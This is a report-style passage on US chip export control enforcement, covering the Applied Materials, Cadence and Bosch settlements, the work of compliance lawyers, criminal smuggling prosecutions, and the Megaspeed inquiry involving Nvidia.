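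The trade staff reasoned that equipment finished in South Korea was foreign-made, and so outside the EAR unless the de minimis or foreign direct product rule covered it. To decide whether it was foreign-made, they asked whether the Korean work had "substantially transformed" it, which is the test customs officials use to determine an imported product's country of origin. The staff gave particular weight to the hours of labor in South Korea and turned their analysis into a checklist. The company's software blocked shipments to SMIC, and employees overrode the block by hand when a shipment met the checklist.

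The EAR does not contain a substantial transformation test. BIS relied on the fact that production for an SMIC order had begun in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and that nearly all the remaining parts had also come from there. Some modules were only stored in South Korea. The equipment was therefore still of US origin and subject to the EAR.

That ended the de minimis argument, because the rule applies only to foreign-made items. A Korean company might build a $3.5 million machine mainly from Korean parts, with $500,000 of controlled US components. That machine would be foreign-made, and controlled US content would make up about 14 percent of its value, below the usual 25 percent limit. In the Applied Materials case, the US parts were not going into a foreign machine, so the staff had no percentage to calculate. Labor hours would not have mattered anyway, because the percentage is based only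 on the value of controlled US content.

BIS did not say how much foreign work or material would have been enough to stop the items from being US-origin. It said that items stay US-origin when the work abroad involves "little or no" foreign parts, which leaves open cases involving more of them. BIS later added a foreign direct product rule covering such equipment, according to the law firm Fenwick, so the threshold matters less for chipmaking machines than it did in 2021.

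The $252,500,300 penalty was the legal maximum, twice the value of the transactions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted 54 shipments worth $118,450,150 and two attempted shipments worth $3.9 million each, for a total of $126,250,150. Settlements at the maximum are uncommon, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The company must also conduct two audits, and BIS can ban it from exporting if it fails to pay or to complete the audits. The compliance staff and executives responsible no longer work there, according to BIS's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) notes that no criminal charges appear to have followed, although a grand jury had subpoenaed the company.

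BIS's order and a statement by Applied Materials (2026) both attribute the violations to a misunderstanding. The company had applied for more than 1,100 licenses, so its staff knew the licensing system and used it. But they started planning the Korean route before the restriction existed, and used it only for SMIC. They had a strong incentive to conclude that the route was legal. A review by an outside export lawyer, or a request to BIS for an advisory opinion, might have caught the error before the first shipment.

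### Cadence and a customer with two names

Cadence, another Californian company, sells software and hardware for designing chips. In February 2015 BIS put China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) on the Entity List for using US parts in supercomputers that BIS believed were used in nuclear weapons work. That same day, Cadence's export control officer emailed colleagues that sales to NUDT would need licenses. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary nevertheless kept supplying Central South CAD Center (CSCC), which was another name for NUDT.

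The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* lists many signs of the connection between CSCC and NUDT. The customer's recorded address, 54 Beiya Road, did not exist, but 54 Deya Road was on the NUDT campus. Sales staff sent CSCC documents to NUDT email addresses, and engineers supervised the installation of equipment at the university. A technician described one site as a "military based campus". In May 2015 an employee warned colleagues to be careful about what they called the customer because the subject was "too sensitive".

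Finance staff outside China saw other warning signs. In April 2020 a credit manager reported finding "literally nothing" about CSCC in English, and a colleague had found nothing in Chinese. A vice president suggested relying on CSCC's payment history, and Cadence then exported another $15.6 million of goods to it. Cadence had asked CSCC for a letter of assurance in January 2019, but evidently did not learn from this who the customer was.

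Cadence staff in China withheld what they knew from compliance personnel, according to the Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. The Anti-Corruption Report's *Cadence’s $140M Settlement Recalibrates Subsidiary Export Control Risks* notes that the company had only one export control officer at the time and that some employees earned commissions for meeting sales quotas.

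Cadence's US legal team discovered the connection in September 2020, when a change in the military end-use rules led it to check customers more closely. It put CSCC's account on hold and moved to end the relationship. By then Cadence had made 56 sales or loans worth about $45.3 million.

Within weeks, Cadence began discussing the transfer of CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that was not yet on the Entity List. CSCC and Phytium shared personnel, and one Cadence employee called them "the same customer". A deputy general counsel supplied draft assignment letters and noted that the contact addresses should all be Phytium's. In November, the same lawyer wrote that "we also know they are related". Cadence transferred software and chip designs to Phytium until February 2021. Because Cadence had reason to know that the original exports were illegal, the transfers also broke General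 Prohibition Ten.

After an internal review, the company put Phytium's account on hold on March 31, 2021, and completed none of the planned hardware transfers. BIS added Phytium to the Entity List eight days later.

The order also covers a failure in Cadence's systems. Three companies, including Huawei and SMIC, could still download software after BIS had listed them and Cadence had cut them off. Most of the downloads were unusable without license keys, which Cadence had not supplied, but the downloads were still exports.

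### Bosch and the advice nobody rechecked

In August 2020 BIS extended its controls on Huawei to more foreign-made goods. Under the revised foreign direct product rule, a German product for Huawei could need a US license because of the machines used to make or test it. Eight days after the rule took effect, a trade compliance employee in Germany told managers at Bosch's sensor subsidiary that its products were unaffected if they contained less than 25 percent US content and none of certain listed items.

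The employee had confused the foreign direct product rule with the de minimis rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026), nine of the eleven sensor models contained parts made with machines that were direct products of US technology or software. The other two contained chips that a contractor had made with such machines. The sensors were EAR99, the lowest classification, which covers items subject to the EAR but not on the control list. They still needed a license because Huawei was the end user.

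The mistake lasted four years, although several people could have corrected it:

- In September 2020 a company that assembled and tested Bosch's chips warned the subsidiary in a letter, and then more explicitly by email, that it might not be able to sell the products to Huawei. Nobody followed up on the email.
- The same month, a compliance specialist in the United States sent detailed questions about production equipment. A sensor executive replied that the products were not affected and that the team was too busy.
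- In February 2021 another compliance employee in Germany correctly said that products made with one supplier's machines must not go to Huawei. Factory staff relied on the 2020 email instead and signed the supplier's certificate.
- In 2023 a prospective supplier cited the rule and pointed to a $300 million penalty against Seagate, which makes hard drives. A compliance employee dismissed this as the supplier's "internal policy".

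Bosch had set up a block on Huawei orders, but compliance staff kept releasing the sensor orders, relying on the first email. A separate group concluded, also wrongly, that the rule did not cover software. In total, Bosch made 109 sales worth $72,369,361.

BIS blamed a lack of expertise and staff. Bosch had more than 400,000 employees, but during most of the period two people in the United States did most of the work on US export controls, and one of them also handled customs. A larger team would have had more time to pursue unanswered questions. But staff gave the correct advice or asked the right questions at least twice, so the order is also evidence that compliance staff had too little authority over a sales decision.

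### Whether to disclose

A voluntary self-disclosure is a company's own report of a possible violation. Bosch disclosed its Huawei sales to BIS and the Justice Department before finishing its internal investigation. The Justice Department then declined to prosecute. Debevoise's *Bosch Declination Offers First Look at National Security Division’s Application* (2026) advises that the department prefers to hear from companies before they know all the facts.

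| Company | Unlicensed sales | BIS penalty | Penalty as multiple of sales | Self-disclosure | Criminal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $126.3 million | $252.5 million | 2.0 | None mentioned in BIS's order | No known charges |
| Cadence | $45.3 million | $95.3 million | 2.1 | No | Guilty plea |
| Bosch | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 0.5 | Yes | Prosecution declined |

The Cadence multiple is slightly above two because the $45.3 million leaves out the Phytium transfers and the downloads. If Bosch had paid twice the value of its sales, its penalty would have been about $145 million.

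Some of that difference is due to disclosure, since BIS's penalty guidelines set a lower starting figure when a company reports its own violation. But Bosch's conduct was also less serious. It sold low-level sensors to a customer it named openly, while Cadence employees used another name to hide that their customer was a military university.

The effect of disclosure on the criminal case is harder to judge. In its letter to Bosch's lawyers, the Department of Justice (2026) listed disclosure first among its reasons for not bringing charges, followed by cooperation, improvements that included 66 new compliance employees, and the BIS penalty. But ECRA makes only willful violations criminal, and Bosch maintained that its mistakes were not willful. Prosecutors might have struggled to prove willfulness even if Bosch had disclosed nothing. Applied Materials apparently avoided charges too.

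Cadence received no credit for disclosure and only partial credit for cooperation, because it failed to volunteer relevant messages or arrange interviews with certain employees in China. Its criminal fine was 20 percent below the maximum. After the two agencies credited each other's penalties, the company paid a little over $140 million in total.

The Justice Department also required Bosch to give up $11,430,098 in profits. It credited $7,829,069 of Bosch's payments to BIS against that sum, leaving $3,601,029, and BIS reduced the cash it would collect by that amount. Bosch therefore paid $36,184,680 in total, the same as the BIS penalty alone.

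These terms make disclosure look attractive, but an in-house lawyer has to decide without knowing how many violations the investigation will find or whether the government would ever have discovered them. The Justice Department's letter does not protect individuals, so the lawyer may be handing over evidence against colleagues. A lawyer who gave the original advice has a personal stake in the decision and should leave it to someone else. Staying silent also creates a practical problem, because once the company knows that an unlicensed machine has reached a customer, General Prohibition Ten restricts it from repairing or servicing the machine.

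### The work inside a chipmaker

The lawyer's first task is to classify products, but the Bosch case shows that the sale of a product with a low classification may still need a license. The lawyer also needs to know which machines made the product and who will use it, so much of the job is getting reliable answers from engineers, suppliers and sales staff. Chip foundries have further duties. Miller & Chevalier notes that a January 2025 rule introduced a customer vetting form and lists of approved chip designers.

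Lawyers also advise engineers on designing chips that stay below the thresholds. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rules. Its peak rate of 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits gives a TPP of 148 × 16, or 2,368. Dividing that by a die area of about 814 square millimeters gives a performance density of roughly 2.9. The less strict part of 3A090 covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2. The H20 fell just below the TPP limit in the first pair and the performance density limit in the second. Someone at Nvidia must have checked the numbers against the regulation, but it isn't public whether a lawyer or an engineer suggested them.

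In April 2025 the government required a license for the H20 anyway. A lawyer can tell a company that its design is legal today, but BIS can restrict the product with a single letter after the company has spent years and large sums on it.

Checking customers takes more than comparing names with the Entity List. CSCC would have passed a name check until June 2022, when BIS added it as an alias for NUDT. The useful information was in expense reports, installation orders and credit files, which compliance staff at a large company may not see unless they ask. For AI chips, a customer's ownership can be just as important because of the headquarters test.

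Companies use software to block shipments, but somebody has to decide when to release them. At Applied Materials and Bosch, the software blocked the orders, but employees applied the wrong rule and released them. Requiring a second specialist to approve every release might have prevented both cases. In another case, the Chinese subsidiary of Exyte, a German engineering company, supplied SMIC without noticing that it needed a license, and BIS blamed inadequate compliance controls.

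License applications are routine work at a large equipment company. Applied Materials filed more than 100 for SMIC alone between 2020 and 2022. BIS can take months to answer even a well-prepared application. Meanwhile, sales staff look for a route that needs no license, and the delay puts pressure on company lawyers to find such a route.

### The Senate's questions to Nvidia

In March 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, questioned whether Nvidia does enough to find out where its chips go. They asked the Commerce Department to pause licenses for Nvidia chips going to China and to intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Their letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cited BIS guidance that "self-blinding" does not protect a company from liability. They argued that if Nvidia could not detect resale by customers in Southeast Asia, it could hardly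 police direct sales to China.

That argument is reasonable but incomplete. Nvidia sells many chips to server makers, who sell to others, so its lawyers may not deal with the final buyer. A licensed Chinese buyer at least has to identify itself and its users. But Nvidia still has to verify what the buyer tells it, and the senators doubted that it could.

On June 1 Warren sent four questions to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and the chair of its board's audit committee, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She asked whether the audit committee considered chip diversion a material risk, and whether it had evaluated export compliance after prosecutors charged people linked to the server maker Supermicro. She also asked about any independent evaluation of the compliance program and what evidence supported executives' statements that there was "no evidence" of diversion.

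The inquiry widened in November to Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for suspected diversion. In a letter published on December 2, the Senate Finance Committee (2026) said Megaspeed had acquired nearly $12 billion of Nvidia chips between March 2024 and June 2025. An earlier letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) had put Megaspeed's purchases since June 2024 at more than $4.8 billion, and neither letter explains the difference. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after Commerce investigators requested records.

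The Finance Committee letter also questions a change in how Nvidia reports sales by location. In its annual report for the year ending January 2025, Nvidia reported more than $23 billion in sales billed to Singapore, 18 percent of its revenue. It later switched to reporting sales by the location of customers' headquarters and stopped giving a separate figure for Singapore. Headquarters location is a sensible basis for judging export risk, since the chip rules also use it, but the old figure would have helped outsiders notice how much business passed through Singapore.

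Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions in the House on December 1. Lawmakers said he had repeatedly told them that Teter was responsible for export compliance, according to ABC News' *Nvidia general counsel faces questions from lawmakers about export controls* (2026). They interviewed Teter the next day.

On December 3, Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate that a global team evaluates potential sales and looks for red flags (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang, 2026). Nvidia had also created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, set up a board committee on national security and export controls, and deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. The new posts could give compliance staff more influence, particularly if the compliance officer can go directly to the board, but they don't show how well the earlier checks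 worked.

*Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026) reports that Huang's statement to the House said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed did not divert chips. Two days later, Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a buyer that it thought was passing them on to China or planned to, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. The later wording would remain true even if investigators proved diversion.

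It also doesn't answer the legal question, because the EAR defines "knowledge" to include more than what an executive believed. Huang could have trusted Megaspeed while employees had information that should have stopped the sales, as happened at Cadence with CSCC. To judge Nvidia's checks, senators would need to see what its staff knew before each shipment and who approved the shipment. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve its records (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

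### Enforcers or enablers

On one reading, company lawyers are the first line of enforcement. Officials see the sales that companies request licenses for, but companies decide for themselves that most sales don't need one. Cadence's legal team stopped sales to a customer that had bought from the company for five years after NUDT was listed. At Bosch, a compliance specialist asked the right questions 18 days after the rule took effect, and the company might have avoided nearly all its violations if the sensor business had answered them.

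Critics see lawyers who help companies sell as much as the law allows. The trade group at Applied Materials worked on a production route intended to keep a restricted customer supplied, and a Cadence lawyer helped move contracts from one customer to a related one. Both went beyond the legal limit, but selling up to the limit is lawful, and clients pay lawyers to help them do it. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,368 complies with a limit of 2,400. Yet if the controls are meant to restrict China's computing power, a lawyer who helps design that chip works against that purpose.

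The settlements contain evidence for both readings, sometimes from the same department. The enforcement reading fits best where lawyers can stop a sale without the business overruling them and can see information that sales staff would rather not share. The second reading is more accurate where sales staff control the facts, or where a compliance team mainly looks for ways around restrictions. It is hard to tell from a job title which reading applies, so a lawyer considering such a post would do better to ask who can release a blocked order.

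Most of the people in these orders may not have been lawyers. BIS refers to a "Global Trade Group" at Applied Materials and "trade compliance personnel" at Bosch. Only the Cadence order clearly gives lawyers an important role, on both sides of the story. Attorney-client privilege may also keep the most relevant legal advice out of settlement papers.

### Sales that never happened

Settlements are a poor sample of this work because BIS penalizes sales that went ahead. Suppose a chipmaker's compliance staff review 10,000 orders in a year, correctly stop 100 and wrongly release two. A settlement may reveal the two, but it will probably not mention the 100. If the staff also block 50 lawful sales out of excessive caution, those will not appear either, because refusing a lawful sale does not violate the EAR. Settlements therefore show only the errors that let sales through, even if compliance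 staff wrongly block just as many.

Self-reporting also skews the sample. Bosch's violations became public after the company looked for and reported them, but a company that never looks may appear to have a clean record.

The Cadence order records that the company stopped supplying a customer, CSCC, which allows a rough estimate of what a legal team can prevent. The 56 sales and loans averaged about $9 million a year. At that rate, CSCC would have obtained about $16 million more in design tools between the September 2020 hold and June 2022, when BIS listed it by name. The true effect was smaller because Phytium received some of CSCC's existing software and designs. The same checks in 2015 could have prevented most of the $45 million in exports.

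Correctly refusing a sale may not deprive the buyer of much. Applied Materials managers believed that foreign competitors could supply most of what SMIC bought from them, so if the trade group had answered honestly, the company might have lost the sales while SMIC bought most of the same equipment elsewhere. Nvidia's best chips are harder to replace, so refusing to sell them could matter more. Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed is one of the few refusals that outsiders know about, but it came after a government inquiry and after Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars' worth of chips.

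Company logs of blocked orders would be better evidence than more settlements, but companies have little reason to publish them. Competitors could use a list of refused customers to decide whom to approach, and investigators would ask about earlier sales to the same customers.

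## What criminal cases and the Megaspeed inquiry show about enforcement

A company can end a BIS case by paying a penalty, even if nobody there meant to break the law. To send someone to prison, prosecutors have to persuade a jury that the person acted willfully. By mid-November 2026, prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to the Department of Justice (2026). They had not charged anyone in the inquiry into Megaspeed, the Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

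### From shipment to indictment

Most export control cases start with BIS special agents. They compare shipping records with license records, subpoena sellers, stop crates at airports and visit data centers abroad to see whether the chips are there. OCC-IS attorneys advise them on searches and seizures. A BIS licensing officer works out whether the item needed a license for that destination on that date, and whether anyone had one. If the officer classifies the chip wrongly, the case can fail.

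The agents then take their evidence to the Justice Department, whose National Security Division has a section that specializes in export control and espionage cases. A US Attorney's office, which prosecutes federal crimes in one district, generally needs the division's approval before it files export control charges. The local prosecutors run the grand jury and know the judges, while the division's lawyers bring knowledge of the EAR and deal with the intelligence agencies when some of the evidence is classified.

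The Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Fanyue "Tom" Gong, a defendant in the $160 million case known as Operation Gatekeeper, shows how Commerce Department investigators hand a case to federal prosecutors. A Commerce special agent swore to the facts before a magistrate judge in Houston on December 2, 2025. The complaint charges Gong with conspiracy and smuggling goods from the United States, and dates the conduct from November 2023.

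At that stage the government needs only probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime. A grand jury must then approve felony charges, unless the defendant waives that right. Before trial, prosecutors decide what evidence they must give the defense, negotiate pleas and try to get records and witnesses from abroad. At trial, they have to prove every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt. They usually can't bring a buyer in China to trial, because China does not extradite its citizens to the United States, so the people who stand trial tend to be those agents could arrest in the US.

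### Proving willfulness

BIS can fine a seller who did not know that a shipment needed a license, but ECRA makes a violation criminal only if it is willful. Most courts take "willful" to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke.

A sales manager who suspects that a buyer is a front and avoids asking may know enough for BIS to impose a penalty. A prosecutor would still need evidence that the manager knew the sale was illegal, such as a message about hiding it from the compliance staff or an earlier warning from a lawyer. Jurors may infer that someone knew a fact from deliberate efforts to avoid learning it, but not from carelessness alone.

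Lies about a shipment are often the best evidence of willfulness, since people who think a sale is lawful have less reason to disguise it, but they don't always prove it. In 2009 a federal appeals court in Chicago reversed the conviction of Doli Pulungan, who had tried to send riflescopes to Indonesia without a license and had lied about where they were going. He apparently believed that the United States still had an embargo on Indonesia, which it had already lifted. The court found too little evidence that he knew the riflescopes needed a license. His case arose under the arms export statute, which also requires willfulness.

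Defendants have more grounds for a defense under the chip rules than they did under the riflescope rules. BIS has rewritten the chip rules repeatedly, and for about a year after May 2025 it was unclear whether sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a license. Someone who made such a sale openly in that period would have a good defense, but someone who sent H100s to mainland China under a false description would not, because those exports needed a license throughout.

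Prosecutors can also charge smuggling, which requires that the defendant acted "fraudulently or knowingly". This may be only slightly easier to prove in practice, because defense lawyers can argue that the defendant still had to know the export was illegal. The maximum sentences differ more. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) reports that prosecutors in Operation Gatekeeper charged Benlin Yuan with conspiring to violate ECRA and the EAR. Yuan faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, while Gong faces up to 10 years in prison on the smuggling charge, according to The Washington Times (2025).

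### The main prosecutions

| Case | Value alleged | Charges | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper, Houston | At least $160 million in H100 and H200 chips | Smuggling; conspiracy to smuggle; conspiracy to violate export controls | One man and his company pleaded guilty; trial of two others postponed in June 2026 |
| Supermicro, Manhattan | About $2.5 billion in servers | Conspiracy to violate export controls, to smuggle and to defraud the United States; one defendant also admitted obstruction | One guilty plea in October 2026; co-founder's trial set for March 2027 |
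| Shipments through Malaysia and Thailand | Millions of dollars in chips | Illegal export of AI technology | Arrests announced November 2025 |
| California technology company owner | More than $300 million in servers | Helping to smuggle servers to China | Arrest announced October 2026 |

In Operation Gatekeeper, Alan Hao Hsu, an American, and his Texas company Hao Global pleaded guilty and admitted smuggling chips worth at least $160 million, according to Arnold & Porter. Prosecutors allege that Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, and Yuan, a Canadian citizen who runs an IT services company in Virginia, independently conspired with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company. A jury might therefore not hold either man responsible for the full $160 million. Both have pleaded not guilty, The Wire China reports.

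At roughly $30,000 a chip, $160 million would buy about 5,300 H100s, seven times the "significant" volume for a data center under the November 2026 remote-access rule. The government seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. That is almost a third of the $160 million, but agents recovered a smaller share of the chips because the seizure included cash.

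In the much bigger Supermicro case, prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker, including one of its co-founders, in March 2026 (Reuters, *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators*, 2026). They accuse the men of conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers (Freifeld, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026).

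*Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor, has admitted four felonies. Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw pleaded not guilty. Patel reports that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defense. The subpoena suggests that investigators were still gathering evidence, though it doesn't mean that Supermicro is a suspect.

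Sun's plea could help prosecutors prove willfulness. Shipping papers can show where servers went, but an insider can testify about what the others understood and said to each other. If Sun testifies, the defense will probably argue that he has a reason to blame his co-defendants because he hopes for a shorter sentence.

Dollar totals in these cases need care. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Probes NVIDIA's Compliance With Export Control Laws and Regulations* (2026) refers to $510 million in diverted servers, which is probably also a figure from the Supermicro case. The larger figure for that case may cover everything the alleged scheme's buyer purchased, while the $510 million may cover the servers that prosecutors could trace to China. If the larger figure is used, the Supermicro case accounts for more than four-fifths of the combined value of the cases in the table, so a successful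 defense in that case alone could sharply reduce the enforcement total.

The owner of the California company is the newest defendant in the table. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that the servers contained export-controlled Nvidia components. An arrest proves little about the strength of the evidence, and no court has yet tested the government's account.

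### The president's announcement and the Houston trial

The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper on December 8, 2025. Hours later, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China. This gave the defense an obvious argument for a jury, that the government was calling the defendants criminals for supplying a product it was about to let Nvidia sell.

Lawyers for one of the men asked for more information about the president's dealings with Nvidia and China, arguing that it might prove their client's innocence. In early June 2026, Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over nonpublic presidential materials. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026), Hoyt had indicated he would dismiss the case if they refused. The Justice Department replied that the communications were privileged.

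Prosecutors must disclose evidence helpful to the defense that is held by the agencies that worked on the case with them. Hoyt went further by treating the president as part of the prosecution team. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise export control cases at the National Security Division, told Bloomberg Tax that the ruling was not entirely surprising, because the administration had so publicly directed the Justice Department's work.

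Hoyt reversed himself within weeks, deciding that prosecutors had met their obligations without the White House records, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). The same order delayed the trial, which had been due to start in mid-June, and the court did not immediately set a new date.

The defense's request seems weak on willfulness. Private White House discussions could not have affected what Gong or Yuan believed in 2025 unless somebody told them. The exports also needed a license when they allegedly took place, whatever the president decided afterward. Experts interviewed by CyberScoop also distinguished prosecuting people for breaking the rules in force from changing those rules later.

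Even if the legal argument fails, the political problem may still make jurors reluctant to convict. Cannon suggested that prosecutors could call a Commerce licensing officer to explain that the president's remarks had not changed the policy at the time. Policy decisions at the top of government can therefore make a case harder for prosecutors to win even when the law the defendants allegedly broke has not changed.

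### How many prosecutors

There appears to be no public figure for how many lawyers in the National Security Division work on export control, let alone on chips. In March 2023, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco announced that the division would add more than 25 prosecutors for sanctions evasion, export control violations and similar economic crimes. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the division's Corporate Enforcement Unit and told its staff to return to their previous posts. Some of them may have kept handling export cases, so it is unclear from this change how many prosecutors the division lost.

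If those lawyers still number in the dozens, they also have to cover drones for Iran, machine parts for Russia and much else. One long trial can occupy several of them for months. Having one more prosecutor could then determine whether a case goes ahead, but only if agents bring the division a case it can prove and senior officials allow it to proceed. The dispute over Megaspeed is about whether senior officials allowed that inquiry to proceed.

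### The Megaspeed inquiry

The fullest official account is the joint statement that the Commerce and Justice Departments issued on November 17, 2026. They said Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Also in June, BIS agents and Singaporean police conducted an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive.

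Nvidia publicly defended Megaspeed after it had stopped selling to the company. In October 2025 an Nvidia spokesman told The New York Times, for *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, that employees had visited that week and "found no evidence of diversion", and he described Megaspeed as "a small commercial cloud". The defense is compatible with the halt in sales, since a careful seller may stop selling before it has proof of wrongdoing. The word "small" is harder to reconcile with Megaspeed's purchases of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment.

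Accounts of the events of August 2025 come mainly from a November 9, 2026 report in *The New York Times*, which relied largely on unnamed officials. While Commerce was still investigating, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the BIS agents on the case. According to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), Teter wrote that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact the agents.

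The agents refused to meet Teter and sent his messages on to Kessler. According to a Commerce official who spoke to the newspaper, Kessler answered by telling them to go on following the rules exactly.

Agents often talk to companies whose products turn up in an investigation, but the agents in this case were alarmed that Nvidia's lawyer had invoked their boss, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). Some officials thought Kessler's contact with Nvidia broke government procedure and could taint the case.

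They had a practical reason to worry. If prosecutors ever charge Megaspeed or its executives, Nvidia's records and employees will probably be part of the evidence. Defense lawyers could demand any messages between Nvidia and Kessler and argue that a favored company had shaped the inquiry. In Houston, the government claimed that the White House was not part of the prosecution team. It could hardly claim the same about BIS, because BIS agents did the investigating.

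Later in 2025 the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work and took over the case. People familiar with the matter told the *Times* that officials made the transfer to protect the investigation from being compromised.

A second account, YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026), is a small outlet's summary of other news organizations' reports. It says that someone at Commerce told investigators in 2025 to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler, weeks after Teter had telephoned him. They were also told not to name Megaspeed in external communications. The department has not said who gave either order. YAC News notes that the sequence does not prove that the call led to the instruction, or that the instruction changed any decision.

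Nvidia told reporters that Teter had approached the department to provide information, understand the requirements and help stop illegal shipments. A BIS spokesman said the bureau "conducts all enforcement strictly by the book".

The Megaspeed inquiry shows how hard it can be to establish where exported chips end up and who uses them. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Singapore police were also investigating the company. Megaspeed said it complied with the law, and Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips were diverted. Lawyers working on such cases may need to trace corporate ownership, verify where chips are located, and determine whether remote access to them breaks any rule.

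No charges against Megaspeed were public as of early December, and in mid-November BIS had still not put the company on the Entity List. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to the Taiwanese news report *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), the company says that Alice Huang left in August 2025 and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

Congress has opened its own inquiries. On November 19, House Democrats wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Nvidia's influence over the investigation (AsiaOne, *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation*, 2026). *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Senate Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17. It also reports that Jensen Huang told the committee on December 3 that he believed people were smuggling computers with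 Nvidia chips into China, but that Nvidia had complied with the rules.

### Procedure held, or access slowed the case

People who defend the handling of the case can point out that the agents refused a meeting they thought improper and reported it, and that their superior told them to follow the rules. When some officials feared that the contact could taint the case, the case went to the Justice Department, where Kessler had no authority. On this reading, Teter's emails achieved nothing for Nvidia. The transfer was also normal, because only the Justice Department can prosecute crimes.

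Critics can point out that Commerce agents had to stop after months of work on the inquiry. Prosecutors usually keep the original agents when they take charge of a criminal case, and a Commerce agent swore the complaint in Operation Gatekeeper at about the same time. The pause therefore needs a further explanation, and the only one reported is the contact between Nvidia and Kessler. Even if everyone acted properly from then on, a general counsel's access to the head of the agency may have set the government back by months.

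The joint statement does not settle the question. The two departments said that Justice took the lead "following" the June 2025 check, which makes the transfer look routine, but they did not say when it happened. The *Times* reported that the halt came late in the year. If so, Teter's emails came between the check and the halt. The departments issued the statement to correct "inaccurate information" and praised Lutnick by name, but they did not mention the emails or the reported pause. Officials were defending their department, so their silence is weak evidence either way.

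Singapore's experience partly supports the critics. Its government asked for US help in September 2025 and said it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). But American prosecutors often share little during a criminal inquiry, partly because grand jury evidence is secret.

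The lack of charges is poor evidence of interference. Large financial and smuggling investigations often take years, and prosecutors generally have five years from an offense to bring charges, so charges over sales in 2024 and 2025 could come as late as 2029 or 2030. Bringing a weak case early could also lead to an acquittal.

On December 3, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported a broader allegation and said that Commerce investigators had turned to the FBI. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes the report as saying that dozens of inquiries into suspected transfers of Nvidia chips to China virtually stopped in 2025. A former official said that "cases died inside Commerce".

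This is hard to compare with the government's count of 17 defendants. Charges filed in 2025 and 2026 may have come from older investigations, or from work that the FBI took over. The count also leaves out cases that agents dropped. The government could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many chip investigations BIS opened, closed and referred each year, without naming any company.

### Lawyers' independence

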